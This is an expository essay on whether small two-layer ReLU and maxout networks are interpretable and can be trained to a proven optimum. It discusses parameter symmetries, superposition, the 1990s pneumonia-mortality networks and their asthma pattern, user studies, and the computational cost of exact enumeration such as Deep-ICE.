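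The other change is rescaling, which multiplies all the weights going into a unit, and its constant, by a positive number and divides its output weight by the same number. For example, 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) always equals 0.5·max(0, 6x₁ − 6x₂ − 6). A reader looking only at the hidden layer would find a weight of 1 on x₁ in the first version and 6 in the second. Rescaling does not change the product of the hidden weight and the output weight, which is 3 in both.

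Restricting each unit's output weight to plus or minus one, as He and colleagues do, removes the ambiguity of scale. The weights still depend on the units of measurement, as in any linear model. Recording income in euros instead of thousands of euros divides its weight by 1,000, so a feature with a small weight may still be important.

Sources differ in how they describe the remaining ambiguity. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a 2020 proof by Petzka and colleagues that a two-layer ReLU network has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, unless two units share a hyperplane. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits the same work, along with a later paper, with finding further redundancies. The exception must in fact be wider than shared hyperplanes, because these two networks compute the same function although each has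 three different hinges:

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

max(0, −x) − 2·max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, 2 − x)

Both networks compute a tent function that rises from zero at x = 0 to a peak of one at x = 1 and returns to zero at x = 2. When x is negative, every unit in the first network is off, while every unit in the second is on and their three large contributions cancel out. A reader could therefore explain the zero output for negative inputs in two different ways, each accurate for its own network.

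This works because x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 2) is exactly zero for every x. Weights fitted to real data will rarely cancel so precisely, so for a small tabular classifier the ambiguity is usually limited to order and scale, and one can learn a great deal about the units from the function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, under certain conditions on the network, recovers the directions of the hidden units by querying the function, even when the answers are noisy. The training data constrain the network much less than the function does, because many different classifiers can make the same number of errors on the data.

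### Several explanations of one network

People often want to describe more than a network's arithmetic. They might say that one unit detects financial distress, or that the network checks for one condition and then for an exception. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such explanations by trying to recover a human-readable algorithm from a network's weights and internal values.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this field's standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

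They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate such as "and" or "or". They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the values of those units and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

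As each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

These networks had two hidden layers, but a single hidden layer allows the same ambiguity. Take a network that computes XOR with two units:

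h(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

| True inputs | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One person might read the first unit as an "or" gate by treating any positive value as "true", and the second as an "and" gate by treating only its highest value as "true". The network then computes "one or the other, but not both". Another person could swap the two labels and arrive at the same description. Both accounts fit all four inputs, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

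Explaining a particular score requires neither account, because everyone can agree that the score is three times the first value minus twice the second. Likewise, for a small credit classifier, the rule that flagged an applicant, the formula in her region and the amount her debt would have to fall are all facts about the function, whatever anyone calls the units. The results of Méloux and colleagues become a problem when a developer claims that a unit "detects financial distress" and offers as evidence only that the label fits.

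Tabular data may also rule out some of the rival labels. A label for a credit network has to fit thousands of applicants with different incomes and debts, while a label for an XOR network has to fit only four basic inputs. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. They also point out that many explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

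### Units that carry several features

A hidden unit is easiest to name when it responds to one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied when this happens in small ReLU networks. They used "feature" to mean a meaningful property of the input, and each input number in their artificial data was one feature. They used "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share dimensions.

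In one experiment, a network with five hidden units had to reproduce ten input features, some more important than others. The result depended on how often the features were different from zero:

| How often each feature is nonzero | What the five units do |
|---|---|
| At least half the time | each unit carries one feature |
| 20% to 50% of the time | three units carry one feature each, and two units share three more |
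| 4% of the time or less | each feature uses a pair of units, and every unit is shared |

For each network shown, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss, so poor training is unlikely to explain the sharing. In a second experiment, a network with 40 units was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each unit was again used for one feature when the features were always nonzero, but every unit was used for many when each feature was nonzero only once in a thousand inputs.

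Shi and colleagues use an example to explain why sharing can be the better solution. A network has to store two yes-or-no features in one number, and each feature is independently true with probability p. The network could store the first feature exactly and always answer "no" for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the first feature minus the second, so that 1 means only the first is true, −1 means only the second is, and 0 means neither is. This fails only when both are true, because the stored number is then also 0, so the expected error is 2p². With p = 0.1, the error is 0.1 for the dedicated version and 0.02 for the shared one.

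This matters for the case for exact training because an algorithm that minimises the error will choose the shared arrangement whenever p is below one half. That arrangement is the more accurate of the two but harder to read. Its errors occur in the unusual cases, where someone has both features and the network treats them exactly like someone with neither.

The toy networks, however, had to reproduce or transform every feature separately, while a tabular classifier for credit only has to produce one score. It does not need to keep age and income apart once it has added up their effects. Even a linear classifier combines all its features in a single sum, and that is not superposition. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt also requires that the value of each feature can be recovered from the units. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that a unit responding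 to several features does not prove superposition. According to work that Shi and colleagues describe, random starting weights can also put several features on one unit in a network that has room to separate them.

For a lender, the cause of the mixing matters less than the result, which is that the unit has no simple name. True superposition is most likely in a table with many rare yes–no columns, such as diagnosis codes or types of court judgment. It is less likely with columns such as age and income, which are nonzero for almost everyone. But when there are far more features than units, a network that uses all the features must mix some of them, because there are not enough units to give each feature its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this point with the pigeonhole principle.

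Keeping K small therefore makes the network shorter but its units harder to name. In the clearest network that Elhage and colleagues describe, six units computed the absolute values of three features. Each feature had one unit that measured its positive side and another that measured its negative side, so a person could easily label all six. That network had twice as many units as features, whereas most of the classifiers in the *Deep-ICE* experiments have fewer weighted sums than features.

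## How such networks have fared with people and in past use

In the 1990s, a research team in Pittsburgh trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The networks were the team's most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients because nobody could tell what they had learned. The case is relevant to whether two-layer networks are interpretable because these networks had only one hidden layer.

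### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, with the aim of identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The main dataset, on which the models were compared, covered 14,199 people admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The models included a neural network, a set of if–then rules, and logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability.

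Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule-learning program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the rule, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. This early care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

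The rule predicted risk correctly, but using it to decide treatment would have been dangerous. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low risk would have taken away the treatment that made the risk low.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew how to repair it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but decided against using the networks because they might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody had noticed. The team used logistic regression instead, which had the same flaw, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

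The data contained other suspicious patterns. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same patients, with a separate graph for each feature and ten more for pairs of features. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Early and aggressive care may again be the reason. Caruana believes the old networks had learned similar patterns, but he infers this from the data, not from the networks' weights.

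The story of the asthma rule comes from these later accounts. The 1997 comparison does not mention the rule, and neither does *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule-learning program in detail. The story is still credible because the 2015 model found the same pattern in the same patients.

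### The size of the networks

Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, described the networks in the mid-1990s. The standard version had 30 inputs, one hidden layer of eight units, and one output. A larger version had 64 hidden units and extra outputs for laboratory results, which it learned to predict alongside the risk of death. These results were unavailable when a patient first arrived, but predicting them during training helped the hidden layer capture the patient's condition. The other publications from the project also describe networks with a single hidden layer:

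| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, mid-1990s | 30 | 8 | about 250 |
| Network in the 1997 comparison | 63 | 8 | about 600 |
| Networks for a second dataset, 2005 | 196 | 64 | 15,104 each, in a group of ten |

Cooper and colleagues' network had only eight hidden units, yet they called neural networks a black-box method and wrote that it is difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned".

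The pneumonia case counts against the reasons that He and colleagues give for calling two-layer networks interpretable. The networks had the shallow architecture that is supposed to allow direct inspection, and each hidden unit had its own hyperplane. The case is weaker evidence against the interpretability of a network with three hidden units and five features, which has only 18 numbers on its input side. But an exact algorithm could not have trained even a small network on the full pneumonia data. The dataset had 46 features, so with two hidden units, the worst-case running time of Deep-ICE would grow with the 93rd power of the number of patients.

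### What the networks gained in accuracy

One of the project's two main measures of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks scored 0.86 to logistic regression's 0.77 on one dataset and beat it by about 0.02 on the other.

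The larger gap exaggerates what the hospital would have lost by choosing a readable model. The figures match those that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) report in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 others. The models predicted whether a patient would die, need intensive care for certain emergencies, or have a severe complication. Some of the results were:

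| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten networks, trained with extra outputs | 0.863 |
| Ten networks, standard training | 0.854 |
| 35 if–then rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

Logistic regression had reached 0.828 with only 1,200 training patients, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that how they chose its variables may explain the drop. The 35 rules used just 22 variables, and their performance was not statistically significantly different from that of the best networks. On the first dataset, the error rates of all eight models in the 1997 comparison were within one percentage point of each other.

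The second way was to rank patients by risk and count the deaths among those ranked safest. Here the training method made a large difference. In the experiments by Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, 1.4% of the tenth of patients ranked safest by a standard network died. The figure fell to 0.74% when the network had the extra outputs and was trained to put patients in the right order instead of predicting each death.

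The total number of errors, which Deep-ICE minimises, would have been a poor guide for this hospital decision. A model that sends everyone home is right about 89% of the time because 89% of the patients survive. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore made their program treat a death among supposedly safe patients as worse than an unnecessary admission, and varied how much worse:

| Cost of a missed death, in unnecessary admissions | Overall accuracy | Share of test patients rated low risk | Deaths among them |
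|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 422 |
| 10 | 73.6% | 67.2% | 88 |
| 30 | 44.6% | 34.9% | 15 |

The test group included 451 patients who died, and the most accurate rules rated nearly all of them as low risk. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated safe. The rules in the last row achieved this, but their overall accuracy was below 50%. An exact algorithm that enumerates networks could also weight missed deaths more heavily, but its developers would first have to notice that the ordinary error count was the wrong measure for this purpose.

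One argument for using the opaque networks anyway is that, as Cooper and colleagues calculated, following the best networks' advice in American emergency departments might save about $1.5 billion a year, in 1994 dollars. Of the 394 test patients the networks would have sent home, five had one of the serious outcomes. Doctors actually sent 280 home, also with five serious outcomes. But 132 of the 394 were treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes they would have done equally well at home. As the asthma pattern shows, some patients may have done well because they were in hospital.

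### Whether the weights would have revealed the pattern

With patience, a reader could have looked for the effect of asthma in the eight-unit network from 1997. Asthma was a yes–no input, with one weight leading to each hidden unit. Each unit's output rose smoothly with its weighted sum of inputs, so a positive asthma weight raised the output and a negative one lowered it. The sign of that weight multiplied by the unit's output weight shows whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk through that unit. Asthma would have lowered the predicted risk for every patient if all eight products had been negative, but with mixed signs the direction of its effect would have depended on the patient's other measurements.

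The inputs made this harder. One of them was the number of diseases a patient had from a list of ten that included asthma. A patient with asthma therefore differed from an otherwise identical patient in at least two inputs, and a reader who looked only at the asthma weights could have got the direction of asthma's effect on the prediction wrong.

Researchers could more easily have run each patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, adjusted the disease count, and compared the two risks. This method doesn't require reading the weights and works just as well on ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Researchers were already probing networks in similar ways. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) measured how strongly each output of a 64-unit network depended on each hidden unit, and found that related tasks shared units.

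The team could have tested all 46 features like this and shown the doctors the results. That would probably have exposed the asthma pattern, and perhaps those for chest pain and chronic lung disease. But an average effect can hide a group of patients for whom the effect is reversed, and looking for such groups could mean checking 1,035 pairs of features. The networks were therefore easier to investigate than the phrase "black box" suggests, but this had little to do with their having one hidden layer.

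The six rule sets in the 1997 comparison were also large, with 204 rules on average, and when rules disagreed, the program added up their strengths to decide. Ambrosino and colleagues had hoped for a model that a doctor could work through on paper, and these rule sets were far too long for that. The asthma rule stood out because a doctor could read it by itself and recognise that something was wrong. A doctor can't check any part of a hidden unit that adds up 46 measurements in the same way.

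### How researchers saw shallow networks when they were the standard

Other researchers of the time also regarded networks with one hidden layer as hard to understand, and rule extraction became a field aimed at turning trained networks into rules or decision trees that people could read. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed the field in 1995 and distinguished methods by how much they used the network's internal structure. Some methods derived rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights and then combined them. Others ignored the weights and learned rules from the network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan, for example, built a decision tree from the classes the network predicted for many inputs.

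Researchers would not have needed these methods if they had found the weights readable. The networks they worked on often had more units than Deep-ICE can handle, so this history does not show whether two or three units are few enough for the weights to be readable.

Statisticians reached a similar verdict on a closely related model. Projection pursuit regression adds up several curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs:

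f(x) = Σₘ gₘ(wₘ·x), for m = 1, …, M

A two-layer network has the same form, but its curve is fixed in advance, whereas projection pursuit learns the shape of each gₘ from the data. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman consider projection pursuit useful for prediction but not for producing an understandable account of the data, because each input enters the model in a complex way. They make an exception for M = 1, where a reader needs only one list of weights and one graph.

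The exception suggests that the difficulty begins when a network has a second unit, because a feature's effect then depends on more than one weight, as in the invented two-unit network.

### A two-layer credit model that people can read

The best example supporting premise 1 is a credit model that Chen, Rudin and colleagues built for a 2018 competition. The credit-scoring company FICO had asked for explainable models that predict whether borrowers will repay, using 23 features of their credit history. The researchers called their entry a two-layer additive risk model and found it as accurate as the other neural networks they tried.

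The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments, recent credit applications, and use of available credit. Within each group, it adds up points for the borrower's values and converts the total into a risk score between zero and one, called a subscale. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the ten subscales and converts it into the overall risk. Monotonicity constraints make the risk move in the expected direction for features where that direction is clear, so a worse record of late payments can't lower a borrower's predicted risk.

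A loan officer can follow a decision in two steps. She first sees which subscales contributed most to the risk, perhaps late payments and credit use, and then finds which values within those two were responsible. The subscales have names because the designers chose their contents before training.

Each subscale is in effect a hidden unit, so the credit model is a two-layer network with ten units. Its constraints make it readable. An ordinary network with the same 23 features and ten units would have the same depth, but every unit would use every feature, for a total of 230 connections between features and units. The credit model has only 23 such connections because each feature belongs to one group. Without the grouping, it would be much like the pneumonia networks. People could still read the model if it kept the grouping and had a third layer that combined related subscales.

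Doctors could have used similar constraints for pneumonia by grouping asthma, chronic lung disease and other illnesses into one subscale and requiring that none of them lower the predicted risk. This would have blocked the asthma pattern before anyone discovered it. It would not have blocked patterns in features that doctors were unsure raised or lowered risk, but those patterns would at least have been visible in a short list. Deep-ICE imposes no such constraints.

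### People working through models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people can simulate a small network. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and confirmed that they had really tried. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a ReLU network, in random order. The data were artificial, and the two to five features were named only by letters, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

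For each model, participants first calculated its yes-or-no answer for a given input, following instructions that guided them through every multiplication and addition. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
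|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues found that people did better than chance with the network on the original input, and that the difference between the network and logistic regression was not statistically significant. On the changed input, the researchers could not distinguish the results for the network from guessing. Some people needed more than half an hour for a network, although even the largest required fewer than 30 multiplications.

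The size of these networks is unclear. Slack and colleagues describe one hidden layer with three units, the size Deep-ICE is meant for. But on the screen they reproduce, participants work through two hidden layers of three units each, which with two features requires 18 multiplications instead of nine. If the screen is accurate, a network with one hidden layer would have been easier, though people also made many mistakes with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer.

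Slack and colleagues also did not give participants the best aid for the second task, the network's linear formula for the region around the input. Someone who had that formula, and knew where it stopped applying, would have faced much the same problem as with logistic regression, where the results suggest that it would have helped only modestly. A maxout classifier written as two or three rules might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

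People took longer to work through more complex sets of if–then rules, but the complexity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Slack and colleagues cite these results from six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people in each.

### People using a model's advice

A loan officer needs to know when to follow a model and when to overrule it, but she rarely needs to repeat its arithmetic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this judgement in randomised experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw models that made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and in whether their inner workings were visible.

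People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, which supports premise 1's claim about small size. But they were no better at following the model when that would have helped, and transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is the likely reason.

In the pneumonia case, researchers and doctors had time to discuss a single strange rule before anyone used the model on patients, whereas participants in the experiments had to judge individual predictions while looking at the model's details. A readable model is useful for checking before use, but the weights of even a three-unit network may distract a doctor who is judging one patient's prediction. A hospital could therefore give the full model to the people who check it and show the doctor on duty only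 the prediction, with a warning when a patient is unusual.

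## Training to a proven optimum: methods and cost

He and colleagues used enumeration to train a rank-2 maxout neuron to a proven optimum in minutes on a dataset with 704 examples and two features. With ten features, no computer could finish the same search. Enumeration therefore supports premise 2 only for very small problems. The proof is also less complete for ReLU networks than for maxout neurons.

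### Why the search is finite

A hidden unit can split the training examples in only a finite number of ways, usually far fewer than the number of ways to mark them plus or minus. Suppose a lender plots four applicants by income and debt, with no three of them on one line. There are 16 ways to mark the four applicants plus or minus, but a straight line with a plus side and a minus side can produce only 14 of them. If the applicants form the corners of a square, the two impossible markings are those in which opposite corners have the same sign and adjacent corners have different signs.

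A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 gives the number of possible splits for N examples with D features:

S = 2 · Σ C(N − 1, d), for d = 0, …, D

The formula assumes that the examples are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line when there are two features, and no four lie on a plane when there are three. For a fixed number of features, S grows in proportion to N to the power D. With 704 examples and two features, S is 494,914, while the number of ways to mark 704 examples plus or minus has 212 digits.

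Each hidden unit contributes one such split, so K units can divide the training data in at most about N^(DK) ways. An algorithm that finds the best weights for every combination of splits is guaranteed to find the best network.

### Fixing the splits first

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, built a training algorithm for two-layer ReLU networks on this idea. Training is hard because every unit has a bend, and the position of the bend depends on the weights that the developer is trying to find. If the developer already knew which units were on for each training example, the bends would no longer matter. The algorithm therefore tries every possibility:

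1. For each hidden unit, choose one of the possible splits of the training examples into those that turn the unit on and those that leave it off.
2. For each unit, choose whether it adds to the score or subtracts from it.
3. Find the weights with the lowest loss among those that produce the chosen splits.
4. Repeat for all other choices and keep the best network.

The third step is manageable because the score of each example is now a linear formula in the unknown weights. If an example turns on the first unit, which adds, and the third, which subtracts, its score is (w₁·x + b₁) − (w₃·x + b₃). The chosen splits require each unit's weighted sum to be at least zero for every example that turns it on and at most zero for the rest, which gives NK linear inequalities in K(D + 1) unknowns.

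Arora and colleagues assume a convex loss, such as the squared error. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a standard solver can find the best weights for each choice in polynomial time. The formula printed in their paper adds up a separate loss for each active unit, but the method works only if the loss applies to the units' combined output. The whole algorithm takes time proportional to 2^K · N^(DK), multiplied by a polynomial in N, D and K for the solver.

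Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, found two gaps in this argument. Arora and colleagues put the number of splits at no more than twice the number of ways to choose D examples out of N. For two examples with two features, that bound is two splits, but lines can produce four. The error is harmless for larger datasets. With 704 examples, the bound misses only two of 494,914 splits. The second gap is more serious, because an algorithm needs a list of the splits and Arora and colleagues gave no way to produce one. Brand and colleagues showed how to list them in time N^O(D), even for examples not in general position.

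He and colleagues make the same complaint about the missing list. They also point out that nobody had published a working program in eight years, and they call the earlier algorithm closer to a conjecture than to a practical method. This is too harsh on the theory, since Brand and colleagues had already closed the gap. The practical criticism is fair, because the algorithm solves a separate convex problem for every combination of splits, which is very slow. It also can't minimise the number of errors directly, because the 0–1 loss is not convex.

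### Hyperplanes through the training examples

Deep-ICE extends incremental cell enumeration (ICE), an algorithm for linear classifiers that He and Little presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. ICE is the K = 1 case of Deep-ICE and relies on a shortcut that works for the 0–1 loss.

Suppose a lender has found the best line for separating good borrowers from bad ones on a chart with two features. She can slide the line until it touches one borrower, then turn it around that borrower until it touches a second, without any borrower crossing the line. The two borrowers on the line cause no errors, because a slight tilt can put each of them on whichever side is correct. The lender could therefore have found an equally good line by checking only lines through two borrowers.

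With D features, the hyperplane can move until it touches D examples. Nguyen and Sanner observed in 2013, without proof, that some hyperplane touching D examples always achieves the minimum number of errors, and He and Little later proved it. The 704 examples with two features give 247,456 lines to check, one through each pair of examples.

Each line also has two orientations, since either side could be the positive one, but the algorithm needs to count errors for only one. If a line misclassifies 600 of the 702 examples not on it, the reversed line misclassifies the other 102.

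Deep-ICE applies the same idea to several hyperplanes:

1. List the hyperplanes that pass through D training examples, and record on which side of each hyperplane every example falls.
2. Form every combination of K hyperplanes.
3. For each combination, try all 2^K ways to choose the positive sides, and count the errors.
4. Keep the combination and orientation with the fewest errors.

For a maxout neuron, the third step needs no further geometry. If the first hyperplane has examples 1 and 2 on its positive side and the second has examples 2 and 3, the neuron puts examples 1, 2 and 3 in the positive class and all others in the negative class. Reversing all the hyperplanes changes the class of only the examples on which they agree, so the program can work out half of the orientations from the other half and has to evaluate only 2^(K−1).

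The sliding argument also applies to maxout neurons, because the developer can move one hyperplane at a time without changing which side any example is on. The program should not always count examples that a hyperplane touches as positive, because it could then report an error that a slight tilt of the hyperplane would remove.

These steps take O(N^(DK+1)) time in the worst case, because there are about N^D hyperplanes and therefore about N^(DK) combinations, and each combination is checked against all N examples. *Deep-ICE* is mostly about generating the combinations efficiently. The program creates them recursively, evaluates them in batches on a graphics card and discards them, so it never has to store the full list.

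### How fast the count grows

He and colleagues' example with 704 training examples, two features and K = 2 shows how many candidates there are even in a very small problem:

- There are 704 × 703 / 2 = 247,456 lines through two examples.
- There are 247,456 × 247,455 / 2 = 30,617,112,240 pairs of lines.
- Each pair has four orientations, which makes 122,468,448,960 configurations.

This is the only real dataset for which they report a proven optimum with K above one. For the other results with two or three hyperplanes, they ran the exact algorithm on selected parts of the data, which does not prove that the solutions are optimal for the full dataset.

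A third hyperplane would multiply the number of configurations by about 165,000, and a third feature would multiply it by about 55,000. If the original search takes five minutes, the search with a third hyperplane takes about a year and a half, and the search with a third feature takes about six months. With both, it takes around 20 million years. The number of configurations for 704 examples grows as follows:

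| Features | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 494,912 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁶⁵ |

Faster computers can handle more examples, but the increase is much smaller than the gain in speed. With two features and K = 2, the worst-case time grows with the fifth power of the number of examples, N, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle about four times as many examples in the same time. With 20 features and K = 3, the time grows with the 61st power of N, and the same machine could handle only 12% more.

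Measurements on artificial data agree with this analysis. With K = 2, He and colleagues found that the running time grew roughly as N^3.96 for two features, N^6.28 for three and N^8.88 for four, so doubling the number of examples multiplied the time by about 16, 78 and 471, respectively.

Memory becomes a problem too. The table that records which side of each hyperplane every example is on has one row per hyperplane and one column per example. At one bit per entry, it takes 22 megabytes for 704 examples with two features, 5 gigabytes with three features and 125 terabytes with five. He and colleagues can avoid storing the combinations of hyperplanes by numbering them and rebuilding each one from its number. But this rules out bounding, a technique that discards whole groups of candidates once it is clear that none of them can be optimal. Their program does not use bounding yet, and they suggest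 it as a way to handle larger problems.

A second hidden layer would make exact training much harder. He and colleagues estimate that the exponent would then include the product of the numbers of units in the two layers, and they consider exact training of deeper networks infeasible. The networks are therefore limited to one hidden layer at least as much because the algorithm requires it as because it makes them easier to read.

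The FICO credit data has 23 features, which is far too many for these algorithms. Even with only 1,000 borrowers, training a single linear classifier would require checking about 3 × 10⁴⁶ hyperplanes. A lender could still use exact training by limiting how many features the classifier may use. There are 253 pairs of features, so at five minutes each, the lender could find the optimal rank-2 maxout neuron for every pair in less than a day. The best of these would be a proven optimum among all rank-2 maxout neurons that use two features, and it would fit on a card as two short rules. Premise 2 is most convincing for problems where very few features are enough.

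### What the proof covers

He and colleagues state their result for both maxout and ReLU networks, but their argument is complete only for a single maxout neuron. The class that a ReLU network predicts also depends on how strongly each unit responds, as we saw with the networks f and g.

The formula He and colleagues give for a ReLU network includes the size of each unit's weights, but their search omits these sizes and covers only combinations of hyperplanes with one plus or minus sign per unit. One sign per unit is also too few. A unit with its hinge at x = 1 can be active to the left or right of the hinge, and it can add to the score or subtract from it, which makes four possibilities instead of two.

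Leaving out the sizes can lead to the wrong optimum. Take three training examples with a single feature, and let a score of zero or less mean the negative class:

| x | True class | Score of f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 0 |
| 1 | positive | 1 |
| 3 | negative | −1 |

The network f classifies all three correctly because its second unit is twice as steep as its first. If both units were equally steep, the score would level off after the second hinge instead of falling below zero, and no other choice of hinges, directions and signs would classify all three correctly. A search that gave every unit the same steepness would therefore report a minimum of one error, although the true minimum is zero.

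Arora and colleagues' algorithm does not have this problem, because the solver sets the size of every weight. A developer could combine the two approaches to minimise errors in a ReLU network. For each combination of splits, the score is linear in the K(D + 1) weights, so finding the fewest errors is itself a linear classification problem, which an algorithm similar to ICE could solve. This would take much more computation, since for two features and two units the exponent of N would rise from 5 to roughly 10.

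The gap matters for the overall argument because He and colleagues present ReLU networks as interpretable models that their algorithm can train to a proven optimum. It doesn't affect the experiments in *Deep-ICE*, which used maxout neurons.

The assumption of general position also limits what the proof covers. Data about people often violate it, because many columns contain only whole numbers or yes–no answers. For example, three applicants with the same debt and zero, one and two missed payments lie exactly on a line. To avoid this, He and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000001 before training. They also remove duplicate entries.

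Even tiny noise can make new splits possible. In the original data, no hyperplane can separate the applicant with one missed payment from the other two. Once noise moves her slightly off the line through the other two, a hyperplane can separate her from them because of a digit in the eighth decimal place. The optimum for the altered data could then be one that no classifier can achieve on the real data.

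A classifier that is optimal for the noise-altered data may also be optimal for the original data. Developers can check this by counting its errors on the original table. If the noise is small enough, every split of the original examples is still possible after the noise has moved them, so the classifier is optimal for both if it makes no more errors on the original data than on the altered data.

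Removing duplicates is harder to justify for categorical data. Suppose 100 applicants gave identical answers and 90 of them repaid their loans. If the developer keeps only one who repaid and one who did not, the outcomes are tied, and the algorithm may reject all applicants with those answers. A better approach is to keep a single point and weight its two outcomes by 90 and 10.

### What no algorithm can avoid

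A cleverer algorithm might reduce these costs, but complexity theory limits how far. The limits depend on which quantities stay fixed while the others grow:

| Result | Fixed | Free to grow | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and co-authors | one ReLU unit | features and examples | NP-hard |
| Froese and Hertrich | two features, no training error allowed | hidden units and examples | NP-hard |
| Froese and Hertrich | four hidden units, no training error allowed | features and examples | W[1]-hard in the number of features |
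| Bertschinger and co-authors | two inputs and two outputs | hidden units and examples | ∃R-complete |
| Brand and colleagues | features and units, with each hidden unit feeding only one other unit | examples | polynomial time |

Brand et al. summarise the results of Goel et al. and Bertschinger et al. ∃R is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

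The two results in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) affect small networks differently. For the first, Froese and Hertrich encode a logic puzzle as a training problem with two features. The puzzle has groups of three variables, and a solution makes exactly one variable in each group true. Four ReLU units can form a long ridge that rises from zero to one, stays level and drops back to zero. They place training examples so that a network can fit them only with ridges that run in certain directions, with one ridge for each variable and one for each group. Each direction stands for a choice in the puzzle. They place further examples where a group's ridge could cross a variable's ridge, and the network fits these only if exactly one of the two ridges passes over each point. A network can therefore fit all the examples only if the puzzle has a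 solution.

This answered a question Arora and colleagues had left open, whether exact training could take polynomial time in the number of hidden units when the number of features is fixed. It can't unless P equals NP. But the construction uses four hidden units for each group and each variable, so a puzzle with ten of each needs 80 units. The result doesn't rule out fast training of networks with two or three units.

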